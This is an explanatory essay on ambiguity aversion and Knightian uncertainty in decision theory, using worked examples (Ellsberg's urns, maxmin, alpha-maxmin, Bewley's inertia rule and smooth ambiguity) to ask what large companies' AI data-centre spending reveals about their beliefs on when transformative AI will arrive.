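# Ambiguity aversion and Knightian uncertainty in corporate decisions about AI

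## Reading beliefs from spending, and why one probability may not be enough

Companies that build capacity for artificial intelligence commit their money before they know how capable AI will become. Many commentators infer that a firm spending heavily on this capacity must think transformative AI is near, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This inference relies on a standard theory of choice, in which a firm gives each possible future one probability and picks the plan with the best average result. Economists have also studied decision makers who cannot settle on a single probability, a condition they call ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. People in this condition often choose differently from people who know the odds. If AI companies do too, it is harder to infer from their spending when they expect transformative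 AI than the standard theory suggests.

A buildout (a large purchase of data centres, chips and power for AI) can seem better evidence of what a company believes than its statements, because it costs so much. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expect $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *The biggest bet in history*, a post from the Canary Institute, concludes from the money committed that the largest buyers "really believe in AGI soon", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The post assumes that hardware loses a quarter of its value each year and that shareholders want a 15% return, and calculates that these four companies and Oracle would need about $670 billion a year in profit. All the software engineers in the United States earn around $450 billion,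 so replacing programmers would not be enough. The post infers that the companies' finance departments must expect AI to raise productivity across much of the economy within four years. It also briefly allows that each company may know that some of them will lose and hope not to be among them, which is different from believing that AGI will arrive soon.

In an earlier version of this idea, *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (Cahn, 2025) imagined a "market-implied AGI probability" that depends on total data centre spending, and compared it with the probability that scientists would reach by their own reasoning. Cahn excluded Microsoft and Amazon from the argument because they seemed to be building for ordinary adoption of models that already existed.

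Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, offer the most formal version. They use revealed preference, which means inferring what people want or believe from what they choose. They assume that before the boom the five companies were only replacing worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, the $155 billion that the companies spent in 2022 then implies a capital stock of $620 billion. They compare this with the roughly $2.45 trillion of actual and projected spending from 2024 through 2027, and calculate that productivity would have to jump by a factor of about 2.7 for the last dollar of that spending to break even.

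That factor measures how far managers think AI has already raised productivity in their sector, not when any further gains will come. Wachter and Wachter also need a probability to model the future. They assume a 50% chance of a second boom in 2029 and a 50% chance of another in 2030, because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at a probability of 0.5. They acknowledge that inferring beliefs from spending could mislead. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, or a winner-take-all race may lead each firm to build for a market that only one can have, while timid managers may build too little. In all of these cases managers still hold a definite belief, and Wachter and Wachter do not consider managers who have none.

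### Expected utility and the threshold probability

Expected utility theory links a firm's choices to the probabilities it assigns. The firm lists the possible states of the world and gives each a probability. For each plan, it multiplies the plan's value in each state by that state's probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the plan with the highest total. "Utility" is whatever scale the firm uses to value outcomes, which for now we assume is dollars.

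Suppose a firm must decide now whether to build. The two possible states are early arrival, in which transformative AI comes by 2030, and late arrival, in which it does not. The payoffs below, in billions of dollars, are invented, and later sections reuse them.

| Plan | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Build (either firm) | +200 | −50 |
| Wait (stand-alone firm) | 0 | 0 |
| Wait (exposed firm) | −150 | 0 |

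The stand-alone firm loses nothing by waiting, but the exposed firm has an existing business that would be damaged if AI arrived early and the firm had not built. Investors in Alphabet worry about something like the exposed firm's position, though the AI that worries them already exists. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, amid fears of AI "cannibalizing the franchise".

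Write p for the probability of early arrival. For either firm,

value of building = 200p − 50(1 − p) = 250p − 50.

The stand-alone firm compares this with zero. It builds if 250p is at least 50, that is, if p is at least 0.20. This is its threshold probability. For the exposed firm, waiting is worth −150p, so it builds if

250p − 50 ≥ −150p, which gives 400p ≥ 50, or p ≥ 0.125.

Both results follow from one rule. Let L be how much worse building does than waiting if arrival is late, and G how much better it does if arrival is early. The threshold is L/(L + G), which is 50/250 for the stand-alone firm. It is 50/400 for the exposed firm, because building gains that firm 200 and also avoids a loss of 150.

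An observer who knows these payoffs and sees the stand-alone firm build can conclude that the firm puts the probability of early arrival at 20% or more. The firm's actual estimate could be 21% or 95%. Because the 20% threshold is far below one half, even under the standard theory a company may build without thinking early arrival is likely, as long as it thinks the payoff is large enough given the odds. An observer who mistakes an exposed firm for a stand-alone one will infer that it puts the probability at 20% or more, when its actual estimate may be 13%.

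A larger investment does not by itself raise the threshold probability. If the firm builds twice as much and both payoffs double, to +400 and −100, the threshold stays at 0.20, because it depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. Bigger spending points to stronger belief only if the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain. With payoffs of +200 and −200, for instance, the stand-alone firm would need a probability of one half. If ordinary demand for computing made the data centres profitable even on late arrival, the firm would build at any p, and we could infer nothing about its timelines from its spending. *The biggest bet in history* and Cahn both rule this out by arguing that ordinary revenue cannot cover the investment, so their inference about belief depends on that claim about payoffs.

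### Risk, uncertainty and the bets that measure belief

All of this assumes that the firm has a p. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, gave the classic reason to doubt that. He used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. An insurer does not know which houses will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, so pooling them makes fire a predictable cost. "Uncertainty" covers cases too unusual to belong to any such group. Knight thought most business judgements were of this kind; the essay *Jousting with the Knightian knights* quotes his remark that they concern situations "far too unique" for statistics to guide. The arrival of transformative AI is an extreme example, since there is no record of earlier arrivals.

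Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty does not settle how a firm will act, though people often cite it as if it did. Knight himself wrote that when a person faces a single isolated case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person expresses an opinion as a fraction, the number of successes expected in a given number of trials, and feels about it as about any other odds. His main reservation was that people seldom treat a decision as wholly isolated, because errors in one partly cancel errors in another. But he made an exception to this for decisions that put a whole fortune at stake, and the largest AI buildouts are closer to that than most business decisions are. If we take Knight at his word, there is little reason to expect an AI company to behave differently from a firm with a definite probability.

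Later theorists defined belief by conduct. In 1926 Frank Ramsey connected a probability of one third with the willingness to bet at two to one. On this approach a buildout is a bet. The stand-alone firm stakes 50 to win 200, which is four to one, and so shows that it puts its chance of winning at one fifth or more. The statistician Leonard Savage completed the argument in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of consistency rules acts as if maximising expected utility with a definite probability for every event, whether or not any statistics exist. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg conceded that if people do obey those rules, much or all of Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty can be measured. He then described a case in which many sensible people do not obey them.

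### Ellsberg's two urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, which are red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour. The unknown urn could have any mix, from all red to all black. A person names a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour and nothing otherwise.

With either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. Ellsberg then asked which urn they would choose for a bet on red, and most preferred the known urn. Most also preferred it for a bet on black.

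Suppose such a person assigns a probability r to drawing red from the unknown urn. Their probability of drawing black from it is then 1 − r.

1. Choosing the known urn for the bet on red means that 0.5 is greater than r.
2. Choosing the known urn for the bet on black means that 0.5 is greater than 1 − r, and so r is greater than 0.5.

The person's choices are orderly, but no single probability fits them, because it would have to be both below and above one half. The person's feelings about money can't explain the pattern either. Every bet here pays either $100 or nothing, so under expected utility the better bet is always the one with the higher chance of winning, however much the person values $100.

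The proof depends on seeing both choices. Someone who saw only the bet on red would infer that the person thought the unknown urn was mostly black, and someone who saw only the bet on black would infer the opposite. Neither observer would see anything inconsistent. Outsiders who study AI companies are in the same position. They see a firm build or not build, but never see the matching choice that would show whether the firm is acting on a single probability.

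Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, from colleagues and seminar audiences, though he noted that a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman strongly supported them. The pattern held under small changes to the setup. When people could first draw a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn, and the sample came out evenly split, they were somewhat less reluctant to use that urn but still paid much less for it than they would for the known one. Some theorists, including Paul Samuelson, followed Savage's rules. Others broke them and stood by their choices after thinking it over, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. Knight had considered almost the same pair of urns and supposed that a person ignorant of the ratio would have to act as though the chances were equal, which these answers contradict.

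A further example shows that the rule people break is Savage's sure-thing principle, under which they should ignore outcomes that two options share. One urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. But when yellow also wins in both bets, they commonly prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Yellow pays the same under either bet, so adding it should not affect the choice. It does because "black or yellow" has known odds, 60 in 90, while black alone does not. Ambiguity is therefore a property of the whole bet, not of any one event in it, and an extra payoff in one state can remove it. For the stand-alone firm, waiting is like betting on the known urn, because it is worth zero whatever the odds. The exposed firm has no such option, because its losses from waiting also depend on p.

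The economist Howard Raiffa thought that people who break Savage's rules need more practice in applying them. In his experiments, students could get around the puzzle by letting a coin decide which colour to bet on. If a share r of the balls in the unknown urn are one colour and 1 − r are the other, the chance of winning is half of r plus half of 1 − r, which is exactly 0.5 whatever the value of r. The unknown urn is then as good as the known one. This argument works well for urns but helps an AI company much less, because it needs a mirror-image bet at the same price, and no seller offers a data centre that earns 200 on late arrival and loses 50 on early arrival.

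The urns also show why it matters that Wachter and Wachter use a single probability, 0.5, for future booms. A person who follows Savage may give red a probability of 0.5 in both urns and treat the urns as equivalent, but most of the people Ellsberg questioned did not.

### What ambiguity is, and some things it is not

Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity, a quality of a person's information that determines how much confidence the person has in any estimate of the odds. It depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how far the evidence agrees. Ambiguity is high when several sets of probabilities look reasonable and the person has little confidence in any one of them over the others. Even then, the person is not totally ignorant of the odds. In the three-colour urn, for example, everyone knows that a third of the balls are red. Ambiguity aversion is the preference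 for bets with known odds over comparable bets with unknown odds. Not everyone has this preference, and a minority of Ellsberg's respondents chose the unknown urn for both colours. Ellsberg wrote that the cautious majority act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though they do not actually expect the worst.

Risk aversion, unlike ambiguity aversion, is a dislike of a wide spread of outcomes even when the odds are known. Suppose the stand-alone firm weighs each dollar lost twice as heavily as a dollar gained. Building then counts as +200 or −100 in utility, and the firm's threshold rises from 0.20 to one third. The firm still acts on one probability, and an observer who knows how it weighs losses can still work out the floor for that probability, whereas under ambiguity the firm may not have a single probability at all.

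Ambiguity exists within a single decision maker, so it differs from disagreement between people. If one company is sure that the probability of early arrival is 0.05 and another is sure that it is 0.40, neither faces ambiguity. The stand-alone firm waits at 0.05 and builds at 0.40, and expected utility describes both choices. Disagreement can still lead to ambiguity. Ellsberg listed widely differing expectations among the signs of an ambiguous situation, along with scanty, unreliable or conflicting information, and named the results of research and development as a likely case.

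By these signs, the timing of transformative AI easily qualifies as ambiguous. Wachter and Wachter cite March 2026 forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, where the median date for AGI was about 2028 and the middle half of the forecasts ran from late 2026 to 2031. They also cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the combined estimate was later, with a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and individual answers were spread over decades. A board that reads both has plenty of information but little basis for settling on a single probability.

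Planners use a broader term, deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies it where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. In the running example, only the probabilities are ambiguous; the firm knows the two possible states and what each plan pays in them. A company under deep uncertainty might also doubt that a data centre designed around today's chips would earn close to 200 on early arrival, and its directors might disagree about whether profit is the right measure in a transformed economy.

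For the narrower problem, the simplest description of the firm's belief is the set of all probabilities it treats as credible. Suppose that set runs from 0.05 to 0.40. Building then has an expected value of −37.5 billion dollars at the bottom of the range and +50 billion at the top. The thresholds of both firms, 0.20 and 0.125, lie inside the range, so expected utility can't be used to decide whether either should build until someone picks a single probability.

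A follower of Savage would say that the range should be reduced to a single probability. If the stand-alone firm treats every value in the range as equally likely, the average is 0.225 and building is worth 6.25 billion dollars, so it builds. But the firm may know very little about whether equal weights are right. *Jousting with the Knightian knights* relates the argument of the economist Vlad Tarko, who defends the use of probability in business but admits that any probability depends on background assumptions. Doubt about those assumptions leads to a collection of probabilities, and weighting them takes further assumptions that can also be doubted. The average here is only 0.025 above the stand-alone firm's threshold, so giving slightly more weight to the low values would reverse the decision.

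In robust models of choice, a firm can act on the whole set of probabilities or guard against error in the model it starts from. There are several such models, and they can lead to different decisions about whether to build. Do they describe AI buildouts better than expected utility does? If so, what could we infer from the spending about when the companies expect transformative AI?

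## Maxmin: judging each plan by the probability least favourable to it

A firm with a set of credible probabilities can act on all of them by being pessimistic about each plan in turn. It works out a plan's expected value at every probability in the set and keeps the lowest figure. Then it picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule, called maxmin, a formal basis in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). If C is the set of credible probabilities of early arrival, then

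maxmin value of a plan = the minimum, over all p in C, of p × u(early) + (1 − p) × u(late),

where u(early) and u(late) are the utilities of what the plan pays in each state. If C holds only one probability, the formula reduces to expected utility.

Maxmin reproduces the choices most of Ellsberg's respondents made. Suppose a person thinks the unknown urn has between 30 and 70 red balls out of 100. The worst case for a bet on red is 30 red balls, and the worst case for a bet on black is 70 red balls, which leaves 30 black. Either way the chance of winning is 0.30, so a $100 bet on either colour is worth $30, compared with $50 for the same bet on the known urn. A person following maxmin therefore prefers the known urn whichever colour they bet on, because maxmin uses a different worst-case probability for each bet.

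### Two axioms about hedging

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which patterns of choice lead to the formula. Expected utility relies on an axiom called independence, which requires a firm that prefers plan f to plan g to keep that preference when each is mixed in the same proportions with any third plan, h. Mixing two plans means averaging their utilities in each state. Gilboa and Schmeidler require the preference to hold only when h has the same utility in every state, and they call this weaker axiom certainty independence.

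*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of why someone might give up the full independence axiom. In an AI version of the example, f pays 1 if AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives late, and g does the opposite. A person with no idea of the odds may consider the two equally good. Suppose each is then mixed half and half with f. Mixing f with itself changes nothing, but mixing g with f gives a sure one half. The person can sensibly prefer the sure payment, which the axiom forbids. Mixing both plans with a sure payment instead of f would not offset the variation in either plan's payoffs, so this reason for changing the ranking would disappear. For example, a $10 billion grant that a firm received whatever it did, and whenever AI arrived, would raise the maxmin value of both plans by $10 billion without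 changing the decision.

The other axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a firm that likes two plans equally to like any mix of them at least as much as either plan alone. Using Raiffa's coin to choose the colour of the bet creates such a mix. The person who thinks there are 30 to 70 red balls values a bet on either colour at $30 and the mix at $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem also assumes that the firm can rank any two plans, that its rankings are transitive and continuous, and that if one plan pays at least as much as another in every state, the firm ranks it at least as high. A firm meets all these conditions if and only if it chooses as though it were applying the maxmin formula with some utility scale and some set of probabilities. Unless the firm is indifferent between all plans, its full pattern of choices determines that set uniquely.

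The theorem doesn't specify where the set comes from. Gilboa and colleagues note that the set represents choices and need not match any probabilities the decision maker has in mind. A board might read forecasts from 0.01 to 0.80 and still choose as though only 0.05 to 0.40 counted. The economist Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference*, proposed basing the set on data by using a statistician's confidence region. That could work for a failure rate estimated from thousands of machines, but nobody has a sample of past arrivals of transformative AI. A company has to build its range from forecasts and arguments, and whoever decides which of them are credible may also determine the investment decision.

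### One firm waits and the other builds

The running example lets p range from 0.05 to 0.40 and measures utility in billions of dollars. Each plan's expected value is linear in p, so its worst case is always at one end of the range.

| Plan | Value at p = 0.05 | Value at p = 0.40 | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build (either firm) | −37.5 | +50 | −37.5 |
| Wait (stand-alone firm) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
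| Wait (exposed firm) | −7.5 | −60 | −60 |

The stand-alone firm waits, because zero is better than −37.5. An expected-utility firm using the midpoint of the range, 0.225, would build.

The exposed firm builds, because −37.5 is better than −60. It would build even if its best guess were only 0.10, which is below its threshold of 0.125. At that probability building is worth −25 and waiting −15, so an expected-utility firm would wait. Under maxmin, the exposed firm doesn't use its best guess. It evaluates building at the lowest credible probability of early arrival and waiting at the highest.

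It is natural to expect a firm that dislikes ambiguity to invest less. That holds for the stand-alone firm, whose alternative to building is perfectly safe. For the exposed firm both plans are ambiguous, and the decision depends on which has the worse bad case. Write a for the lowest credible probability and b for the highest. The stand-alone firm builds only if a is at least 0.20, whatever b is. The exposed firm builds if

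250a − 50 ≥ −150b, which simplifies to 5a + 3b ≥ 1.

With a at 0.05, the exposed firm builds once b reaches 0.25. If a new forecast raises the highest probability of early arrival that both boards consider possible from 0.20 to 0.30, the exposed firm switches from waiting to building and the stand-alone firm does nothing. An observer can therefore learn about the ends of a firm's range from its maxmin choice, but not about the middle.

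More ambiguity can also make an exposed firm less willing to build. Suppose its range extends a distance w on either side of a midpoint m. The firm then builds only if m ≥ 0.125 + 0.25w, so widening the range evenly makes it slightly more reluctant. The effect is much stronger for the stand-alone firm, which builds only if m ≥ 0.20 + w. With a best guess of 0.10, the exposed firm builds because its range extends much further above the guess than below it. Widening the range evenly would favour building only if early arrival cost the waiting firm more than $250 billion, because only then would the value of waiting vary more with p than the value of building.

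The exposed firm does better still if it can build part of the project. Suppose it builds a fraction x, and the payoff and the protection for its existing business both scale with x. In billions of dollars, it then gets 350x − 150 if arrival is early and −50x if it is late. These are equal at x = 0.375, where the firm loses $18.75 billion in either case, and every other size has a lower maxmin value. An expected-utility firm with the same payoffs would build the whole project if it put the probability of early arrival above 0.125, and none of it if it put the probability below that. The maxmin firm builds three eighths of the project as insurance whenever its range of probabilities includes values on both sides of 0.125. Real data centres may not protect a business in proportion to their size, but the example shows how a firm could make a large investment without deciding whether early arrival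 is likely.

### Extreme caution and a milder version

Many people find maxmin too cautious. Suppose the stand-alone firm consults ten advisers. Nine give probabilities between 0.25 and 0.40, and the tenth gives 0.05. Without the tenth adviser, building would be worth at least $12.5 billion at every credible probability, and the firm would build. If it counts the tenth adviser as credible, it waits, however good the other nine are. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the complaint and trace it to a condition they call caution. A cautious decision maker ranks an uncertain plan above a sure one only if the uncertain plan is at least as good at every credible probability.

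Part of the complaint comes from confusing the least favourable probability with the worst outcome. The worst outcome of building is a loss of 50, but its maxmin value is −37.5 because even the lowest credible forecast gives a 5% chance of winning 200. The two values are equal only if the firm treats a probability of zero as credible. Gilboa and colleagues also point out that a firm can act on a smaller set of probabilities than the evidence allows. The stand-alone firm could drop the tenth adviser, for instance, but it would need a reason.

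Another way to soften the rule is to count the best case as well. In alpha-maxmin, the firm gives a weight α to a plan's lowest expected value and the remaining weight, 1 − α, to its highest. For the stand-alone firm, building is then worth

−37.5α + 50(1 − α) = 50 − 87.5α.

This is at least zero when α is at most 0.57, so the firm can lean somewhat towards pessimism and still build. The exposed firm builds at every α, because building is ahead by $22.5 billion even at full pessimism and the gap grows as α falls. At α = 0.5, a firm in this two-state example makes the same choice as an expected-utility firm that uses the midpoint of the range, 0.225, as its probability. When α is below 0.5, the formula describes a firm drawn to ambiguity.

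The extra flexibility makes the theory less precise, because the formula does not fix α and quite different firms can reach the same valuation. A firm with α = 0.5 and a probability range from 0.05 to 0.40 values building at $6.25 billion, and so does a fully pessimistic firm whose range starts at 0.225.

### Judging the project or the whole firm

So far the exposed firm has compared its total position if it builds with its total position if it waits. Managers often ask instead how much the project adds. Compared with waiting, building adds 350 on early arrival (the 200 it earns plus the 150 of damage it prevents) and loses 50 on late arrival. The expected gain is 400p − 50, which runs from −30 at the bottom of the range to +110 at the top. The worst case of −30 is below the zero from doing nothing, so the firm waits.

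The decision has flipped even though the firm's beliefs and payoffs are the same as before. This can't happen under expected utility, because the firm uses one p for everything, so the difference between the two plans' average payoffs equals the average difference between their payoffs. A maxmin firm that looks at its total position judges building at p = 0.05 and waiting at p = 0.40, though p can't have both values. When it looks only at the project, it has to use the same p for both plans.

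Under certainty independence, adding a payoff to both options is guaranteed to preserve their ranking only if that payoff is the same in every state. Moving from the project's payoffs to the whole firm's adds the waiting payoffs to both options. These differ by state (−150 on early arrival, 0 on late), so the theory permits the ranking to reverse. The stand-alone firm's waiting payoff is always zero, so it makes the same choice under both framings.

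For firms like the exposed one, any project that passes the incremental test also passes the whole-firm test, but some projects pass only the whole-firm test. This follows from Gilboa and Schmeidler's result that the maxmin value of two sets of payoffs added together is never less than the sum of their separate maxmin values, because bad cases at opposite ends of the range partly cancel. The incremental test leaves out part of a project's value as a hedge.

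The framing a company uses may depend on who reviews the project. Business schools teach managers to judge projects by incremental cash flows, and a finance team reviewing one more data centre probably does so. If the team also leaves out the damage that the project would prevent, it counts only +200 and −50, and its worst case is −37.5. A board asking whether the company could survive a rival's breakthrough is more likely to compare total positions. This is conjecture about how companies organise their reviews, but if it is right, a maxmin company might refuse an expansion when an operating division proposes it and approve the same expansion as a matter of strategy. The whole-firm framing fits the theory better, because a plan in the theory includes everything the decision maker ends up with in each state. A shareholder with a diversified portfolio could go further and count a loss at one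 AI company against a gain at another.

### Keeping the status quo unless every probability favours change

The incremental test is whether building is at least as good as waiting at every credible probability. It is almost the same as the rule Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 from a different starting point. Bewley dropped the assumption that a decision maker can rank any two plans, so if building is better at some credible probabilities and worse at others, the firm has no preference between them. As *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains, such a firm could make a series of contradictory decisions. Bewley ruled that out with an inertia assumption, under which the firm keeps to the status quo unless an alternative is clearly better at every credible probability.

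Gilboa and colleagues show how Bewley's rule and maxmin can be used together. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Bewley's rule ranks one plan above another only when it is better under every credible probability. This ranking is objectively rational but leaves many pairs of plans unranked. Maxmin gives a subjectively rational ranking that covers those pairs too, by comparing each plan with a sure amount. For the exposed firm, waiting is as bad as a certain loss of 60 and building is as bad as a certain loss of 37.5, so if it has to choose, it can rank building above waiting.

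Under Bewley's rule, both firms in the example keep to the status quo. The gain from building ranges from −37.5 to +50 for the stand-alone firm and from −30 to +110 for the exposed firm, so neither firm has a plan that is better under every probability it considers. Both wait if the status quo is to wait and build if it is to build. The result therefore depends on which plan is the status quo, which the rule does not specify.

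For the largest AI companies, whose yearly spending has more than quadrupled since 2022, the status quo is hard to identify. If it is owning the data centres they already have, then every addition must be better than the status quo under every credible probability, and companies facing this much ambiguity about AI's arrival should have stopped adding long ago. If it is spending the same amount as last year, only the increases must pass that test. But managers and investors may have come to treat growth itself as the status quo. A flat budget would then have to pass the test, and for a stand-alone firm it does so only if even the highest credible probability is below 0.20. Companies with identical beliefs could therefore freeze their spending or keep raising it, depending on what they regard as the status quo.

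When a company would have to pay a contractual penalty for cancelling an order, expected utility can explain why it continues, because the penalty changes its payoffs. Bewley's rule makes a distinctive prediction only where stopping would be free and the company carries on anyway.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend letting a default decide by pointing out that doctors follow common practice unless they have good reason to deviate from it. They concede that this legitimises status-quo bias, which economists usually regard as a mistake. The defence seems weaker for AI spending than for medicine, because a budget that has grown quickly for a few years reflects much less accumulated experience than common medical practice does.

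### Is it rational to choose this way?

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made the best-known attack on maxmin and related theories in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), and published the argument the next year as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They accept that people make Ellsberg's choices but deny that these choices are rational. Their test of rationality is whether people would stand by their choices after seeing what the choices imply. They exempt from this criticism Bewley's theory and minimax regret, a rule based on how far a plan can fall short of the best alternative.

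One of their examples, about sunk costs, uses Ellsberg's three-colour urn, in which only the share of red balls is known. A maxmin player can pay $3 for a ticket that wins $10 if the ball drawn is yellow. The player then learns whether it is yellow and, if not, bets on red or black for a $10 prize.

1. Without the ticket, the player prefers to bet on red, because the chance of red is known to be one third.
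2. With the ticket, the player plans to bet on black, because winning on "black or yellow" has a known chance of two thirds. That plan is worth $6.67 − $3 = $3.67, against $3.33 for the bet on red without the ticket, so the player buys it.
3. Suppose the ball is not yellow. A player who keeps to the plan now bets on black, while one who never bought a ticket bets on red. They have the same information and face the same bets, and differ only in having spent $3 that neither decision can recover.

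A player might instead reconsider after learning that the ball is not yellow. The player would then switch to red, because the chance of red is now at least one third, while the chance of black could be zero. Before the draw, a plan that includes this switch amounts to a bet on "red or yellow", which has a maxmin value of only $3.33. A player who foresees the switch would pay up to $3.33 to avoid being told whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that anyone who pays to avoid free and relevant information should be embarrassed.

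The economist Marciano Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that these results come from a trade-off that every theory of ambiguity faces. A theorist would like to allow every attitude to ambiguity, to have people judge later choices only by what can still happen, and to have them carry out their original plans. A theory can do any two of these, but not all three. On this view, the player who avoids information does so to secure a commitment, as smokers do when they throw away their cigarettes, and not out of dislike for information itself. Information never harms people who can bind themselves to a plan, because they can ignore it. Siniscalchi is less comfortable with the player whose bet depends on the $3, but sees no logical inconsistency there either.

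Siniscalchi shows that the theories are coherent, but not that a board should want to follow them. The objection does not apply to a single decision to build or wait, because nothing remains to be decided afterwards. It matters more for companies that build in stages and learn about AI in between. A finance director would have trouble explaining to shareholders why they turned down free research on AI timelines for fear that it would upset the plan.

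Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer a rival explanation of Ellsberg's results. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet often knows more or can influence the odds, as when someone sells a used car, so it makes sense to be wary. People then carry the habit into experiments where nobody can tamper with the urn. Some AI deals resemble the used car sale, because a company selling computing capacity may know more than the buyer about future demand, but no seller controls when transformative AI arrives. If ambiguity aversion is a misplaced habit, companies with large analytical staffs should be among the first to lose it, and expected utility would describe their buildouts better than maxmin does.

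Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that relying on a single probability can also be irrational. Savage's axioms require only that beliefs be consistent. People who are certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every axiom, but their belief is irrational because the evidence contradicts it. The same standard counts against inventing a probability when the evidence does not support one. They describe a health official who must decide whether to vaccinate all newborn babies when the vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, at unknown rates. They argue that it would not be rational for the official to pick a probability arbitrarily and act as if it were known. They also consider it imperfect to follow a default or guard against the worst case, and conclude that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational.

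This defence of maxmin is stronger for AI companies than for people betting on urns. Symmetry between the colours gives a bettor some reason to settle on one half, but a company has no comparable reason to settle on 0.225.

Even so, a cautious company need not be averse to ambiguity. *A Bayesian Model of Knightian Uncertainty* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2013) describes people who follow expected utility but are unsure of the process that generates their future income. If they cannot smooth their consumption over good and bad years, they take precautions that may look excessive to an outsider. A company that could not borrow to cover a $50 billion loss might likewise refuse to build at a probability of 0.225, even though its belief is definite.

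## Smooth ambiguity and robust control: limited fear of a wrong model

A maxmin firm either counts an extreme forecast in full or ignores it. Two economic theories allow something in between. In smooth ambiguity, the firm puts weights on the credible probabilities and marks down plans whose expected value varies a lot across them. In robust control, the firm starts from one reference probability and guards against others nearby, worrying less about those further away. Each theory has a number that sets how strongly the firm worries, so we can work out how much worry it takes to change a decision about building.

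### Putting weights on the credible probabilities

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed this formula:

value of a plan = the sum, over all credible p, of μ(p) × φ(expected utility of the plan at p).

Here μ(p) is the weight the firm gives to p being the right probability, and the weights add up to one. Economists call these weights second-order beliefs because they are beliefs about which probability is right. The function φ turns each expected utility into a score. If φ is a straight line, only the average probability matters, and the firm maximizes expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens out as expected utility rises, a fall in expected utility lowers the score more than an equal rise increases it. The firm therefore dislikes plans whose expected utility depends on which p is right.

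A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where ambiguity aversion increases with a. With this function, adding the same sure amount of utility to two plans never changes which one the firm prefers. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that only linear and exponential functions have this property.

Suppose the stand-alone firm puts half its weight on 0.05 and half on 0.40. Building is then worth −37.5 or +50 billion dollars, and waiting scores −exp(0) = −1. With a = 0.002, building scores −1.078 at the lower probability and −0.905 at the higher one. The average is −0.991, slightly better than −1, so the firm builds. With a = 0.01 the two scores are −1.455 and −0.607. They average −1.031, and the firm waits. It switches where

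exp(37.5a) + exp(−50a) = 2,

which gives a of about 0.0066.

Suppose an exposed firm puts one seventh of its weight on a probability of 0.40 and the rest on 0.05, for an average of 0.10. An expected-utility firm with that average probability would wait. The exposed firm also waits when *a* is below about 0.075, but builds when *a* is higher. The table converts each plan's score into the sure amount, in billions of dollars, that the firm would like exactly as much as the plan.

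| Ambiguity aversion, a | Stand-alone firm builds | Exposed firm builds | Exposed firm waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.25 | −25.0 | −15.0 |
| 0.01 | −3.0 | −28.8 | −16.9 |
| 0.1 | −30.6 | −36.0 | −40.9 |
| No upper limit | −37.5 | −37.5 | −60.0 |

The bottom row repeats the maxmin values. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that as ambiguity aversion grows without limit, the smooth ranking approaches the maxmin ranking over the probabilities with positive weight.

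A little ambiguity aversion strengthens the exposed firm's preference for waiting, but a lot reverses it. Waiting is ahead by $11.9 billion at a = 0.01, compared with $10 billion at a = 0, because the expected value of building varies more with p than that of waiting does. The one-in-seven chance that waiting is worth −$60 billion outweighs everything else only when a is large. A value of 0.075 is large, since a firm with that much aversion, facing a plan whose expected value is equally likely to be +$10 billion or −$10 billion, would pay about $3.4 billion to have the average for certain. At a = 0.0066, it would pay about $0.33 billion. Mild ambiguity aversion is therefore enough to stop the stand-alone firm from building, whereas this exposed firm builds only if its aversion is strong.

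### The size of the project starts to matter

Doubling both of the stand-alone firm's payoffs doesn't change its decision under maxmin or under expected utility with dollar payoffs. With the exponential φ, it has the same effect as doubling a, so a stand-alone firm with a = 0.005 would build the original project but refuse one twice as large. If firms behave this way, bigger spending is evidence of stronger belief even when the ratio of possible loss to possible gain stays the same.

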